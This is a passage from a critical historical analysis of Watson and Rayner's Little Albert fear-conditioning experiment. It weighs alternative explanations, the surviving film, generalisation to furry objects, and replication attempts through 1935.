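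The mask test at 12 months 21 days suggests that handling could teach Albert to fear an object, as the noise of the steel bar was meant to. He cried at the mere sight of the mask only after the experimenters had forced his hand onto it three times. He may have learned in those few minutes, without any noise, that the mask meant somebody was about to grab him. The experimenters also kept taking his thumb out of his mouth, and removing a baby's comfort is itself likely to make him cry.

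Handling does not explain all of Albert's distress. He had met these animals just as suddenly at the baseline and had reached for them. At the end of the second session he cried on seeing the rat, before anyone put it on him, and five days later he whimpered at the sight of it. The objection is therefore strongest for the final session, where he let the rat approach and became upset only after it touched him. The experimenters could easily have settled the point by showing every object at a fixed distance without touching Albert, or by forcing his hand onto a block and taking his thumb out of his mouth while no animal was there.

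### Punishment for touching

On the first day, the experimenters struck the bar when Albert touched the rat, so he may have learned through punishment rather than Pavlovian conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, the noise follows the sight of the rat whatever the child does, whereas in punishment, a form of instrumental or operant conditioning, it follows something the child does, and he learns to stop doing it.

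Harris traces this reading to an unpublished conference paper by R. M. Church and says its appeal is that it explains Albert's reluctance to touch the animals without assuming he felt any emotion about them. Similarly, a person who has had a shock from a faulty lamp may leave the switch alone without being afraid of lamps.

Some of the odder details in the notes suggest that Albert might have learned not to put his hands on the animals. He often held his hands up and away from them. A month after the last pairing, he pushed at the coat with his feet but never touched it with his hands, and he used his feet on the rabbit too. He had been fingering the rabbit's fur when the experimenters struck the bar.

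Harris himself did not find strong support for the punishment account. He counted at least four pairings in which the noise did not depend on anything Albert did, and several more in which the notes are unclear on this point. He did not list the four, but the notes clearly describe three, all at 11 months 20 days. Albert had already been avoiding the rat for ten days by then, so these three pairings cannot show how the avoidance began. The answer depends mostly on the five pairings of the second session, for which Watson and Rayner recorded no exact timing.

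Albert's whimpering and flight at the sight of the rat are harder to explain by punishment, since he could have avoided the noise by not touching the rat. But the two kinds of learning can occur together, and a child punished with a loud noise for touching a rat may also come to fear the rat. To separate them, Watson and Rayner would have had to keep the rat out of Albert's reach, perhaps behind glass, and strike the bar on a schedule that did not depend on his movements. If he had still come to cry at the rat, punishment could not have been the reason.

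Unlike the objections about sensitization, age and handling, this one implies that Albert did learn something about the rat from the pairings. If it is right, he learned what happened when he touched the rat, and Watson and Rayner were wrong mainly in calling the result an emotional reaction.

### What the experimenters expected

Watson had published his theory of learned fear before the experiment, and he and Rayner recorded Albert's reactions themselves. They knew which object Albert was facing and what he was supposed to feel about it. Sherman's students named infants' emotions quite differently when they could not see the cause, which shows how much such knowledge can influence a judgment. Watson and Rayner's notes also mix descriptions with judgments. Another observer could check "fell to right side", but "fear reaction slight" and "completely negative" leave the reader to guess what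 Albert did.

Powell and colleagues considered confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember what fits one's beliefs, a more plausible source of Watson's inaccuracies than fraud. The notes support this view, because someone inventing a fear would hardly have recorded that the child gurgled and cooed as he crawled away from the rat, or that he was not afraid of it while sucking his thumb. Watson and Rayner appear to have written down what they saw and then drawn a stronger conclusion than it supported. Their expectations also cannot explain the plainest observations, such as Albert crawling towards the edge of the table until an adult had to catch him.

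Adults' expectations can affect a baby's behavior as well as the notes they take on it. Infants look to the people around them when they meet something strange, which psychologists call social referencing. Powell and colleagues point to moments in the baseline footage when Albert seems to look towards Watson. At the last test, he looked intently at the experimenter while the rabbit sat in front of him. If the adults tensed up as they brought out an animal they expected to frighten him, he could have taken his cue from them.

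The remedy for both problems is blinding. The person who showed Albert the objects should not have known which animal had accompanied the noise. Others who did not know the hypothesis should have scored his behaviour from film, with the baseline and later tests in random order and the animal hidden wherever possible. Researchers could still do a rough version of this scoring with the surviving film.

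### The film

Watson's film, which the Stoelting company distributed from 1923, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of the notes, though it does depend on the choice of scenes. Powell and colleagues counted 34 clips of Albert, totaling five minutes. The clips last from 2 to 31 seconds and average 9. The film is silent, somewhat blurry, and shot from a single angle.

The clips form three episodes. The first two show Albert's motor skills and his first encounters with the test objects, before the training. The third, filmed a few months later, shows Albert's reactions to the rat, the other animals and the furry objects after the training. The clips don't show what happened before or after them. Powell and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that Watson generally left out stretches where Albert did something irrelevant, and that there may have been many of them.

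Selection of this kind makes the film a poor guide to how often Albert showed fear. It also gives it some value against Watson. If he wanted to persuade an audience, he presumably kept the most convincing reactions he had, so that weak reactions on the screen suggest there were few stronger ones in the footage. (They say little about sessions that he did not film.)

Powell and Schmaltz made the most direct use of this evidence in *Did Little Albert Actually Acquire a Conditioned Fear of Furry Animals?* (*History of Psychology*, 2021). They compared Albert's filmed reactions before and after the training and judged the conditioning "largely ineffective", as quoted by Olson. According to Simply Psychology's summary, they noted that the film shows only the baseline and later tests, and none of the pairings. In the later footage, Albert is at first indifferent to the rat and tries to crawl over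 it. He cries only when someone puts the rat on his hand, and Powell and Schmaltz thought this had probably just startled him.

Powell and Schmaltz took a similar view of Albert's reactions to the rabbit, the dog, the coat and the mask. The reactions were mild and inconsistent, and could have come from surprise or from an inborn wariness of objects that loom close to the face. They concluded that everything in the footage fell within the normal range for an infant, so it could be explained without conditioning.

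They also asked why so many people have seen a conditioned fear in these clips. Viewers read in the titles that conditioning has taken place, so they look for its effects and readily find them. People may also find it easy to believe that a helpless baby was conditioned because they think of behaviourism as a manipulative science. Powell and Schmaltz suggested that Watson made the film partly as promotion, hoping to raise money for a centre to study child development. This could explain why he left out the pairings and rearranged the test clips.

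The analysis is a serious problem for anyone who cites the film as proof, because a baby who tries to crawl over a rat does not have a phobia of rats. The analysis is less decisive about whether Albert ever learned to fear the rat, because the footage appears to contain nothing from the second session, when he fled, or from the session five days later. The notes also record a weaker reaction to the rat by the end of the study, and Watson and Rayner admitted a loss of intensity. If Albert acquired a fear in February and had largely lost it by the end of March, the film would look much the same as if he had never been afraid.

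The film is also silent, so viewers cannot hear whether the experimenters struck the bar during the rat clip. If the clip was filmed when Albert was 11 months 20 days old, as Powell and colleagues thought likely for the later footage, it comes from a day when the experimenters did strike the bar as they put the rat on his hand. The footage is open to interpretation too. In *Little Albert*, Fridlund, Goldie and colleagues watched the same few minutes and saw signs of a neurological impairment.

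Each clip has an alternative explanation, but those explanations may not be correct. Albert may have cried when the rat touched his hand because it startled him or loomed toward him. That does not explain why he had earlier reached for the same sort of animal, although several months of growth might explain the change. Based on the film alone, a lasting and powerful fear looks unlikely, but a brief or mild one remains possible.

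### From withdrawal and crying to fear

Even if the pairings did teach Albert to avoid the rat, whether he learned to fear it depends on what counts as fear. Watson's own definition supports his claim less than he assumed. When Albert saw the rat without the noise, he showed little of the pattern that Watson had listed for inborn fear. He puckered his face once and cried once, but the notes never mention that he caught his breath or clutched at anything. Most often he leaned or crawled away, which is not on Watson's list.

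Albert also reacted differently to the rat than to the noise of the bar. The noise made him jump and fall forward with his face in the mattress, or topple to the right. The rat made him draw back and turn to the left. This difference is harder to explain with Watson's idea that the rat became a substitute for the noise than with the modern account that Lewon and Domjan give. A child can move away from a rat he sees, but he can't escape a sudden clang behind his head. The difference doesn't undermine the claim that Albert learned to react to the rat, but it means that similar behavior can't be used as evidence that he felt the same emotion in both cases.

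Crying and withdrawal also have causes other than fear. Babies cry from anger, tiredness and pain, and they turn away from food they dislike. Psychologists infer fear with more confidence when several signs suggest it, for instance when a child avoids an object, protests about it, and shows a change in pulse or breathing at the sight of it. Harris thought that the technology of 1920 could not measure emotion reliably. Watson expected most of an emotional response to be internal, but he recorded almost only what he could see.

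Some of Albert's reactions did not look like fear. When he gurgled and cooed while moving away from the rat, he may have been pleased to be getting away, or he may have begun to treat the procedure as a game. At the last test he pushed the rabbit away but also handled its ear. Watson and Rayner described a similar "strife" between withdrawal and the wish to handle things when he faced the coat.

Some learning theorists might explain Albert's calmer moments with the two-factor theory of phobias proposed by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer. On this theory, a person first acquires a fear by Pavlovian conditioning and then learns to escape or avoid its object because doing so brings relief. Someone who has escaped need not look frightened, so Albert would have been calm because he had already moved away. Harris objected that Albert did not avoid the animals consistently enough for this explanation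 to work. At the last test, he touched the rabbit when he could have kept avoiding it.

Ambivalence does not rule out fear. Many people are afraid of a dog and still want to stroke it, and a curious infant has even more reason to feel both ways. Thumb-sucking does not rule out fear either, because a baby who can calm himself with his thumb may have been frightened a moment earlier. (Simply Psychology reports that Watson removed the thumb more than 30 times, but Watson and Rayner gave no number.) These reactions do rule out the idea that the rat reliably terrified Albert. They fit better with a wariness that competed with curiosity and that a toy or a thumb could overcome.

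The notes support little more than "learned wariness." It seems more likely than not that the pairings made Albert more cautious with the rat, because his reaction changed so quickly, appeared before the rat touched him and was still there after five days. "Fear" is a natural word for his state during the short period when he also whimpered and fled. But nearly everything Watson and Rayner wrote down also fits the description of a child who had become jumpy and had learned not to touch rats.

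## Whether the fear spread to other furry objects

Watson and Rayner concluded that Albert's fear had transferred from the rat to other things, and that the number of such transfers "may be very large". He should have gone on reaching for other animals if he had learned only to leave the rat alone, and he might have cried at almost anything new if the noise had made him jumpy in general. But Watson and Rayner tried only a handful of objects, and more than a third of their tests provide no evidence about transfer.

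### Which tests count

Albert's reaction to an object can show transfer only if nobody had already paired that object with the noise. A test that meets this condition is an *uncontaminated transfer test*. The table sorts every presentation after training began, except those of the rat and the blocks, and counts the two observers who offered Albert their hair as one test.

| Session | Uncontaminated | Contaminated |
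|---|---|---|
| 11 months 15 days | Rabbit, dog, sealskin coat, cotton wool, Watson's hair, two observers' hair, Santa Claus mask | None |
| 11 months 20 days, small room | Rabbit, twice; dog, once | Rabbit, twice |
| 11 months 20 days, lecture room | None | Rabbit, twice; dog, twice |
| 12 months 21 days | Mask, once; coat, twice | Rabbit, once; dog, once |

Thirteen of the 21 presentations pass, seven of them from a single day. One of the thirteen is only part of a trial. When the rabbit appeared for the second time at 11 months 20 days, Albert first saw it without the noise and reacted exactly as he had the time before. The noise came later, so his first reaction still counts.

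This sorting weakens two of Watson and Rayner's further conclusions. They had no uncontaminated test of transfer in new surroundings, because they had paired both the rabbit and the dog with the noise just before taking Albert to the lecture room. Their claim that transferred reactions last for more than a month depends on the mask and the coat alone. The mask adds little, because Albert cried that day only after the experimenters had forced his hand onto it. The published baseline list does not name the coat, so nobody can check whether he liked it before the conditioning.

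Harris points out that the 1921 article by Watson and Watson omits that Watson and Rayner had paired the rabbit and the dog directly with the loud noise when Albert was 11 months 20 days old, so his later reactions to them look like strong transfer.

Even a positive result can be weak evidence that the fear spread. At 11 months 20 days, Albert saw the rabbit shortly after a new clang with the rat, and the dog shortly after two clangs, the second with the rabbit. Both animals had also upset him five days earlier. The tests at 11 months 15 days are the best available, because Albert had heard no clang for five days and none of the new objects had yet upset him. But he saw the objects in only one order. He got his blocks back after the rabbit and after the dog, but the notes record no such break between the coat, the wool, the hair and the mask, so some of his distress at the later objects could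 have been left over from the earlier ones.

### The objects compared

Watson and Rayner did not give the colours of most of their objects. Harris (2011), in *Letting Go of Little Albert*, describes the rat, the rabbit and the coat from Watson's film, and his earlier article lists the dog and Watson's hair among the things that were not white. The notes have no scale for the strength of a reaction, so the grades in the last column are based on the notes' wording.

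| Object | Colour | Hair or fur | Alive | In the baseline list | Reaction at 11 months 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (conditioned stimulus) | White | Fur | Yes | Yes | Moderate: whimpered; later scurried away |
| Rabbit | Brown or grey | Fur | Yes | Yes | Strong: burst into tears before it touched him |
| Dog | Not white | Short hair | Yes | Yes | Moderate: shrank back; cried when it came at his head |
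| Sealskin coat | Black | Fur | No | No | Moderate to strong: fretted; cried when it was close |
| Cotton wool | White | Neither, but fluffy | No | Yes | Weak: kicked it away; later avoided it less |
| Watson's hair | Not white | Hair | Yes | No | "Completely negative", with no details |
| Two observers' hair | Not recorded | Hair | Yes | No | None: played with it |
| Santa Claus mask | Not recorded; beard presumably white | Beard | No | "Masks with and without hair" | "Pronouncedly negative", with no details |
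| Wooden blocks | Not recorded | None | No | No | None: played with them |

### Did the fear spread by whiteness?

Of the objects Albert avoided, a dark rabbit produced the strongest reaction and cotton wool the weakest. The wool was the only object besides the rat that was certainly white. If the fear had spread because of whiteness, the wool should have upset him more than the black coat did. Many textbooks nevertheless say that he came to fear white, furry things.

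Whiteness is the easiest of the possible explanations to reject. It doesn't explain why Albert cried at the rabbit and the coat. He disliked the mask, which probably had a white beard, but he disliked several dark things at least as much. He was calm about the wool, though that could be because paper covered most of it and he saw little of the white.

### Did it spread by furriness?

Fur better explains which objects upset Albert. The rabbit, the dog and the coat all had fur, the Santa Claus mask had a beard, and Watson had hair. Even Albert's mild reaction to cotton wool makes some sense, because cotton wool is fluffy but not much like an animal's coat.

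Albert immediately played with the hair of two observers, which is awkward for the furriness account. According to Harris, the observers were Watson's two female assistants. In 1979 Harris had guessed that one of them might be Albert's mother, and remarked that nobody knows how familiar they were to Albert. A baby may well tolerate hair on someone he knows and trusts, so Albert's play does not refute the account outright.

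But if the person matters that much, Watson's own hair is poor evidence for the account. Fridlund and colleagues describe Watson as presenting the objects in the film. He was presumably present for all seven clangs that Albert had heard with the rat, so Albert may have learned to be wary of him directly. The test with Watson's hair counts as uncontaminated only because the experimenters never deliberately paired Watson with the noise. Albert reacted in opposite ways to hair presented three times in quick succession, so the people probably mattered more than the hair.

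A narrower version of the claim is that Albert feared only living things with fur or short hair. Harris judged this impossible to establish, because only the blocks and the observers' hair fell outside the supposed category. Albert also fretted and cried at the coat, which counts against this version because a coat is not a living thing.

The choice of test objects is a more serious problem than any single result. After the training, apart from the familiar blocks, Watson and Rayner deliberately tested Albert only with hairy or fluffy things. If he had become wary of every strange object, furry or not, they could have recorded the same reactions.

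### Or was he wary of anything strange?

In the notes, the experimenters "presented" things to Albert, which sounds gentler than what they did. Harris writes that they sometimes tossed animals at him and shoved the coat at him, and that Watson put on the Santa Claus mask and crawled towards him at eye level. A man approaching like that might upset an eleven-month-old baby whether or not the mask had a beard.

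General wariness also makes sense of an odd feature of the tests at 11 months 15 days. Albert cried at the rabbit, the dog and the coat, but did not cry at the rat, the only one of them that the experimenters had paired with the noise. A fear that began with the rat and weakened as it spread should have been strongest for the rat itself. The result is less surprising if the size of a thing and the way it came at him mattered more than its likeness to a rat. (The wool, which lay still on his feet, troubled him least.)

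The baseline tests count against the simplest form of this explanation, that Albert was always wary of strange things. At almost nine months, he had mostly reached for the same kinds of objects. In the film, according to Fridlund and colleagues, he barely startles at a burning newspaper or at Watson in the mask, although both come within inches of his face. If he was wary at 11 months 15 days, something had changed, and if the regular tests twelve days earlier included the same objects, it had changed quickly. Ordinary development seems too slow to account for that, but he had heard seven clangs in the meantime. The explanation then becomes a form of sensitization, in which the clangs made him more fearful in general and the rat's presence hardly mattered.

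One small observation suggests that Albert was reacting to fur rather than to strangeness. He encountered the cotton wool and the paper around it together, but avoided the wool and played with the paper. This is the nearest thing in the notes to a comparison between a furry and a smooth object, although Watson and Rayner did not plan it as one. It is not strong evidence, because somebody had just laid Albert's hand on the wool and because paper may have been familiar to him.

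Watson and Rayner could have made better comparisons using objects from their baseline tests, which included masks with and without hair. After the training, they could have shown Albert a hairless mask and a bearded one in the same way to see whether he avoided both. They could also have shown him burning newspapers again, which were strange and moving but had no fur. The published notes record no later test with a hairless mask, burning newspapers, or the monkey from the baseline tests.

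### Why the blocks do not settle it

Albert never showed fear of the blocks, the one object without fur that Watson and Rayner used. But the blocks differed from the rabbit in much more than fur. They were a familiar toy, and the experimenters also used them to quiet him.

The blocks lay still until Albert picked them up, whereas the animals moved and came at him. The experimenters also put the blocks away during conditioning, so he never heard the clang while they were in view. An infant who could learn that the rat meant noise could perhaps also learn that the blocks meant quiet. When he got them back some time after the rabbit test, he played with exceptional energy, which would fit such learning but could also have been relief.

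Fridlund and colleagues think that Albert had poor eyesight, and that he may also have liked the blocks because still objects with sharp edges were easier for him to see and handle. Other researchers dispute their diagnosis, but even if it is wrong, many things besides the absence of fur could have made the blocks attractive.

According to Harris, the psychologist Martin Seligman used this comparison in the 1970s to support preparedness, his hypothesis that evolution has made some objects easier to learn to fear than others. Seligman contrasted Albert's fear of hair and fur with his calm around the blocks. But the blocks were less new to Albert than the coat, and the experimenters did not shove them at him as they did the coat, so the contrast is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

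### Generalization gradients

Psychologists usually describe the spread of a learned response with a *generalization gradient*, a curve that shows how the response changes as the test object becomes less like the conditioned stimulus. An experimenter trains the response to one point on a measurable scale, such as the pitch of a tone, and then tests other points at known distances from it. Suppose a person has learned to expect a shock after a tone of 1,000 hertz. If he reacts strongly to that tone, less to one of 1,200 hertz and hardly at all to one of 2,000, the curve peaks at the trained tone, and its slope shows how far the learning spreads. If he reacts equally to all three, the curve is flat, and he may just have become jumpy about sounds in general.

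*Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, describes an experiment that could produce such a curve. Participants look at a picture of a room in which a desk lamp lights up blue or green. During training, an unpleasant but not painful electric shock follows one colour on 62.5% of its appearances and never follows the other. The researchers later add three more colours and still give shocks after half of the trained colour's appearances, which should keep the learning from fading during the tests. The colour without shocks provides the comparison that the blocks could not, because it comes from the same lamp and differs from the trained colour only in hue.

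Albert's objects cannot be placed on a single scale of similarity to the rat. They differed from it in size, colour, texture, smell, warmth and movement, and a ranking by one of these would contradict a ranking by another. The coat is more like a rat than the dog is if fur matters most, but less like one if movement does. Watson and Rayner also tested most of the objects only once or twice, did not vary the order systematically, and described the reactions in words that nobody can place on a common scale. If the results from 11 months 15 days formed a curve, it would peak at the rabbit rather than the rat.

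An experimenter also cannot safely judge from appearance which objects a subject will treat as similar. In *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014) used a matching task to teach people two arbitrary groups of four abstract figures. They then paired one figure with electric shocks. Participants sweated more, as measured by skin conductance, and expected a shock more, both for that figure and for the others in its group. An eleven-month-old has had no such training, but he may still group things in ways adults would not expect. Albert could have grouped the coat with the rabbit because both were furry, or because the same people pushed both at him on the same table.

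Macmillan Learning's *What Became of Little Albert?* (2014) nevertheless describes a kind of gradient in these tests, in which Albert's fear spread to some extent to the rabbit, the dog and the coat, "but not to more dissimilar objects". That is hard to reconcile with his clear dislike of the mask, which looks less like a rat than a rabbit does. He also avoided the cotton wool at first. The things he accepted were his own toys and the hair of two people he may have known.

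### The strongest claim the tests support

The best evidence that the fear spread is that Albert drew back from the rabbit and the dog at 11 months 15 days. Both animals are in the baseline list, and nobody had yet struck the bar in the presence of either. Both also belong to the class Watson had named in his 1919 prediction, moving, furry animals. Albert's reactions to the coat and the mask also suggest that the fear spread, though the coat has no recorded baseline and the notes hardly describe his first reaction to the mask.

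These tests support the claim that, after the frights with the rat, Albert was wary of at least two other animals that had not frightened him before. They do not establish that he was wary of them because they had fur, and they cannot show that he would have accepted the rabbit if he had heard the same seven clangs with no rat in the room. Watson and Rayner's suggestion that such transfers are very numerous goes well beyond the evidence from a few animals, some hair and a few fluffy objects.

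Watson and Rayner also tested Albert with only one rat and one rabbit, as Harris observes. They never showed him a second rat, so nobody knows whether his reaction would have spread even to other rats.

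## Attempts to repeat the experiment, 1924 to 1935

Testing a second infant could have settled many of the doubts about Albert, but Watson left Johns Hopkins in 1920 and his own research ended there. Other psychologists tried to repeat the result over the next fifteen years. Harris regards their failure as a serious problem for clinicians who cite Albert as a model of phobia. Reese, who defends the original experiment, reviewed the same studies and concluded that none had tested it properly.

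They disagree mainly about the noise. If the noise does not frighten the child, Watson's theory does not predict that he will learn to fear anything shown with it.

### Noises that did not frighten

By Reese's count, only one other experiment of the period tried to condition fear itself in an infant. In 1929 the American psychologist Horace English reported more than 50 trials in which he tried to teach one of his own children to fear a duck decoy by making a loud noise. Albert had heard the steel bar with the rat only nine times. English's child never came to fear the duck, but English acknowledged that the noise did not frighten the child either.

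Reese writes that this child was one of English's daughters, but Harris, in his later essay, writes that it was English's son. A daughter seems more likely, because Reese was examining the details of the experiment, while Harris mentioned the experiment only in passing as he recalled what he had once read for a seminar.

Reese criticizes English for persisting with a noise that clearly did not work. He prefers what he calls bench research, in which the experimenter adjusts the procedure in response to what happens, and he counts Watson and Rayner's study as an example. This flexibility is risky, because an experimenter who keeps adjusting the procedure until the expected reaction appears has many chances to see it. But English could have tested noises before the first pairing without that risk, as Watson and Rayner had done with Albert.

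The British psychologist C. W. Valentine had a similar difficulty in 1930, when he tried two experiments on one of his daughters. He first used opera glasses as the neutral object, but the stimulus meant to frighten her had no effect. He then used a caterpillar, which she already disliked, so it was not neutral. Neither experiment could show whether conditioning works.

Valentine's daughter disliked a caterpillar before he had done anything to her, which is a problem for Watson's claim that children learn their fears of animals. She might have had an earlier fright that her father did not see, or picked up the dislike from someone else. But an unlearned aversion explains the observation at least as well, and both Valentine and English believed that some fears arise without conditioning.

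Valentine also watched his five children in everyday life and, according to Harris, found no conditioned fear from loud noises. Reese points out that Valentine watched only occasionally. To see a fear form naturally, he would have had to be present when the child was frightened near something harmless, and again when the child next encountered it. His observations were therefore unlikely to reveal conditioning even if it was common.

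Hagman's 1932 experiment used artificial thunder. He gave each of 25 preschool children a single training trial, and only one showed any fear. Hagman suspected that the thunder had been ineffective.

Studies of newborns suggest why so many experimenters had this trouble. According to Reese, Irwin found in 1932 that a loud sound startled newborn infants but never made them cry. His sound was a pure tone, and Watson had written that pure tones "are not very effective" at causing fear. Taylor, whose sound may have varied in loudness from one infant to the next, also failed to get the reaction that Watson and Morgan had described. Watson and Rayner gave the dimensions of their bar but did not record how loud the noise was, so nobody could be sure of reproducing the sound that upset Albert.

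### Bregman's fifteen infants

The largest experiment on infants in this group was Bregman's, published in 1934. She tried to change the attitudes of 15 infants to plain objects. *The Classical Conditioning of Positive and Negative Attitude Change* (Brender, 1971) describes these objects as blocks of wood and curtain material. Bregman paired some objects with a rattle or a ten-second melody, which she expected the infants to like, and others with an electric cow-bell, which she expected them to dislike. If the infants learned, they should have come to treat the two sets differently.

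This design, called differential conditioning, guards against mistaking sensitization for learning, because general jumpiness should affect both sets equally. Bregman found no difference between the two sets, and Harris reports that Bregman failed to condition any of the 15 infants.

Reese considers Bregman's experiment irrelevant to Albert because the procedure was different. That seems too strict, since she was testing the same principle with a better comparison. His criticisms of how she carried out the test are more convincing. The infants had few training trials and had to learn about several objects at once, so they may not have had enough experience with any one object. Bregman also used a very complicated system for scoring their reactions. Above all, the infants disliked the cow-bell, but it did not frighten or startle them.

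The psychologist Edward Thorndike described Bregman's stimuli differently in *The Psychology of Wants, Interests and Attitudes* (1935). He wrote that the bell caused "fear or startle" and that the rattle and melody caused "relief, contentment, and interest". If he had been right about the bell, the result would have been strong evidence against Watson, because 15 infants would have been frightened repeatedly without learning to fear the objects that accompanied it. But Reese found that Bregman's own results do not support Thorndike's description. The bell was merely unpleasant, and the rattle and melody were at most mildly pleasant.

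Bregman's failure fit Thorndike's own theory. According to Blumer's *Review of The Psychology of Wants, Interests and Attitudes*, Thorndike held that people form their wants and attitudes through repetition and reward. Giving someone a new interest requires first getting him to respond in the desired way and then rewarding the response. On this view, ringing a bell beside a block should not be enough to change someone's attitude toward the block. But Bregman used the rattle and the melody as unconditioned stimuli, not as rewards for a response, so her results could count against Watson's theory without directly supporting Thorndike's.

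### Learning without obvious fear

H. E. Jones had more success in 1930 with a different measure. He paired a mild electric current with a light or one of several sounds, and recorded an infant's galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical properties caused mostly by sweating. Harris reports that the infant acquired a persistent skin response to these signals. Jones published another article on emotional conditioning in 1931.

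This result shows that infants can learn to connect a harmless event with an unpleasant one, which rules out one explanation of the failures. It also shows that the signal does not have to be an animal. Jones measured the response with an instrument, so his result depended less than Watson and Rayner's on an observer's opinion of what the child felt.

However, people also sweat slightly when something surprises or interests them, so the skin response does not measure fear alone. The infant may have learned to expect the current without fearing the light. Reese lists H. E. Jones and Moss among those who succeeded in conditioning infants with unpleasant stimuli, and Bregman, Gauger, Hagman, Herring and Valentine among those who failed. In his view, none of them used a stimulus strong enough to cause fear. The successes therefore support Watson's general idea of learning by association more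 than his claim about emotion.

### Fears that children already had

Mary Cover Jones looked for children who were already afraid and tried to cure their fears instead of creating new ones. *The Elimination of Children's Fears* describes her study, conducted under Watson's guidance, of 70 children aged three months to seven years in an institution for temporary care. She lived in the building and tested the children with a snake, a white rat, a rabbit, a frog, masks, loud sounds and other things. Most showed no visible distress.

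In the same article Jones wrote that she had also demonstrated fear conditioning in children between one and four years old, and said that a separate paper, "Conditioned Fear in Children", would appear in 1924. A successful experiment would be the most direct support for Watson and Rayner from the period. But neither of her two 1924 articles on removing fears describes the experiment, and without the procedure or results her claim is weak evidence.

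One of Jones's cases does show a child acquiring a fear. Vincent, aged 21 months, laughed and reached for a rabbit on 19 January, even when someone pushed it against his hands and face. Later that day he was in a playpen with a girl called Rosey, who cried when she saw the rabbit, and he immediately became afraid too. He was still afraid more than two weeks later. On 6 February another child led him to the rabbit and persuaded him to touch it, and he laughed again.

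Rosey's crying was a noise, but Jones wrote that Vincent ignored it in the ordinary playroom. It affected him only when the rabbit was there. The record is brief and covers one child, with no comparison, but it includes a clear test before the fear began and does not depend on a steel bar. It also suggests that children may often pick up fears from one another, which Watson's examples of slamming doors and thunder leave out. Jones thought this might be the most common source of harmful fears.

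### Peter and the rabbit

In *A Laboratory Study of Fear*, Jones (1924) described her best-known case, a boy called Peter, as "almost to be Albert grown a bit older". He was 2 years and 10 months old when the study began. When an experimenter behind a screen slipped a white rat into his crib, he screamed and fell flat on his back. A girl called Barbara then picked up the rat while Peter watched from a chair, but he did not play freely again for 25 minutes.

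The next day Jones showed Peter several objects. He cried at a fur rug, a fur coat, a hat with feathers and some cotton. He picked up a white ball and showed no fear of a blue woolly sweater, a wooden doll or a white toy rabbit made of rough cloth. These tests separate whiteness from furriness much better than Albert's did, because Peter accepted two things that were white but not furry. But they cannot show how a fear spreads from one object to others, because nobody knew which object had frightened him first.

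Jones admitted that she did not know where Peter's fear came from. She thought it unlikely that he had ever met a white rat, and concluded that his fear of the animals was probably not directly conditioned. She nevertheless called the fears she treated "transferred", which assumes an original fright that nobody had seen. Peter's case therefore bears on Watson and Rayner's fourth question, how to remove a fear that a child already has, but cannot be used to answer their first, whether an experimenter can condition a child to fear an animal.

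Peter feared the rabbit even more than the rat, so Jones chose the rabbit for the treatment. At first she brought him to play with three other children who were not afraid of it. She measured his progress in 17 steps, from fear of a caged rabbit anywhere in the room to letting the rabbit nibble his fingers. To check the order of the steps, she asked six graduate students and instructors to rank them by increasing tolerance, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 with hers. By the seventh session Peter had walked over and touched the rabbit's back.

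He then caught scarlet fever and was away for two months. As he and his nurse were getting into a taxi to leave the hospital, a large dog jumped at them and frightened them both badly. When he returned to the laboratory, his fear of the rabbit was back at its early level. Jones blamed the dog. Her explanation would fit Watson's prediction that a fright from one furry animal can make a child afraid of others, but Peter had also been ill, had seen an adult frightened, and had spent two months away from the rabbit.

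Time away may have been enough to cause the relapse. Jones had trained another boy, Bobby, for three days until he could touch a rat without showing fear. When she brought the rat back after nearly two months without it, he ran out of the playpen and cried, although she mentioned no new fright.

Jones next used a method she called "direct conditioning". She sat Peter in a high chair, gave him food he liked, and brought the caged rabbit as near as she could without interrupting his eating. On 10 March he cried until she moved the rabbit 20 feet away. On 29 April he asked where the rabbit was, patted it, and wanted help lifting it onto the window sill. By the end he no longer feared cotton, feathers or the fur coat, and he was much calmer with rats and the fur rug.

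It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the food. Several of Peter's sudden gains came on days when another child approached or held the rabbit, or when a student assistant whom he adored was present. Jones acknowledged that she had rarely used any method by itself, and she did not compare Peter with a similar child left untreated over the same weeks. But she recorded children who still feared an animal after two weeks to two months without seeing it, which makes it less likely that Peter simply grew out of his fear.

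Jones also took one physical measurement that Watson and Rayner had not attempted, Peter's diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between heartbeats). It was 65 outside the laboratory and 80 when she held the rabbit close to him. The comparison is weak because the two readings differed in location as well as in the rabbit's presence. She could not repeat the measurement because a routine medical examination the next day left Peter suspicious of instruments.

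Across all 70 children, Jones reported complete success only with direct conditioning and with social imitation, in which a frightened child joined others who were at ease with the animal. These resemble two of the methods Watson and Rayner had planned for Albert. A third planned method, repeatedly confronting the child with the object, worked for a boy called Godfried, but Jones thought repetition alone was more likely to strengthen a fear. She also warned that a careless experimenter might teach a child to fear the food used in direct conditioning.

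### How close were these studies to the original?

The table sets the main studies beside Watson and Rayner's.

| Study | Children | Objects | Stimulus used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Rayner (1920) | One boy, 11 months when training began | Live rat | Clang of a steel bar, which made him cry; nine pairings with the rat | Whimpered, cried and fled from the rat, then reacted less strongly |
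| Jones (1924), Peter | One boy, 2 years 10 months | Live rabbit | Food he liked | An existing fear largely disappeared |
| English (1929) | One infant, his own child | Duck decoy | Loud noise that did not frighten; more than 50 trials | No fear of the duck |
| Valentine (1930) | One of his daughters | Opera glasses; caterpillar | Ineffective with the opera glasses | No conditioning shown; she already disliked the caterpillar |
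| H. E. Jones (1930) | One infant | A light and various sounds | Mild electric current | A persistent skin response |
| Hagman (1932) | 25 preschool children | Not stated | Artificial thunder, once each; one child showed fear | Conditioning unsuccessful |
| Bregman (1934) | 15 infants | Wood and cloth | Cow-bell that the infants disliked but did not fear; few trials | No difference between the two sets of objects |

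None of these experiments paired a live rat, or at least a similar animal, with a noise that had already made the same infant cry, as a close repetition would have done. Calling them failed replications is therefore misleading. They leave Watson and Rayner's result with Albert more or less as it was, with all the weaknesses of a study of one child.

Reese considers Watson and Rayner's experiment a success, arguing that it used a form of reversal design. In such a design, the experimenter observes behaviour before, during and after a treatment, so that the subject serves as his own comparison. The design is most convincing when the behaviour returns to its earlier level once the treatment stops and changes again when the treatment resumes. Albert's reaction weakened and then recovered after another clang, but sensitization could also produce that pattern.

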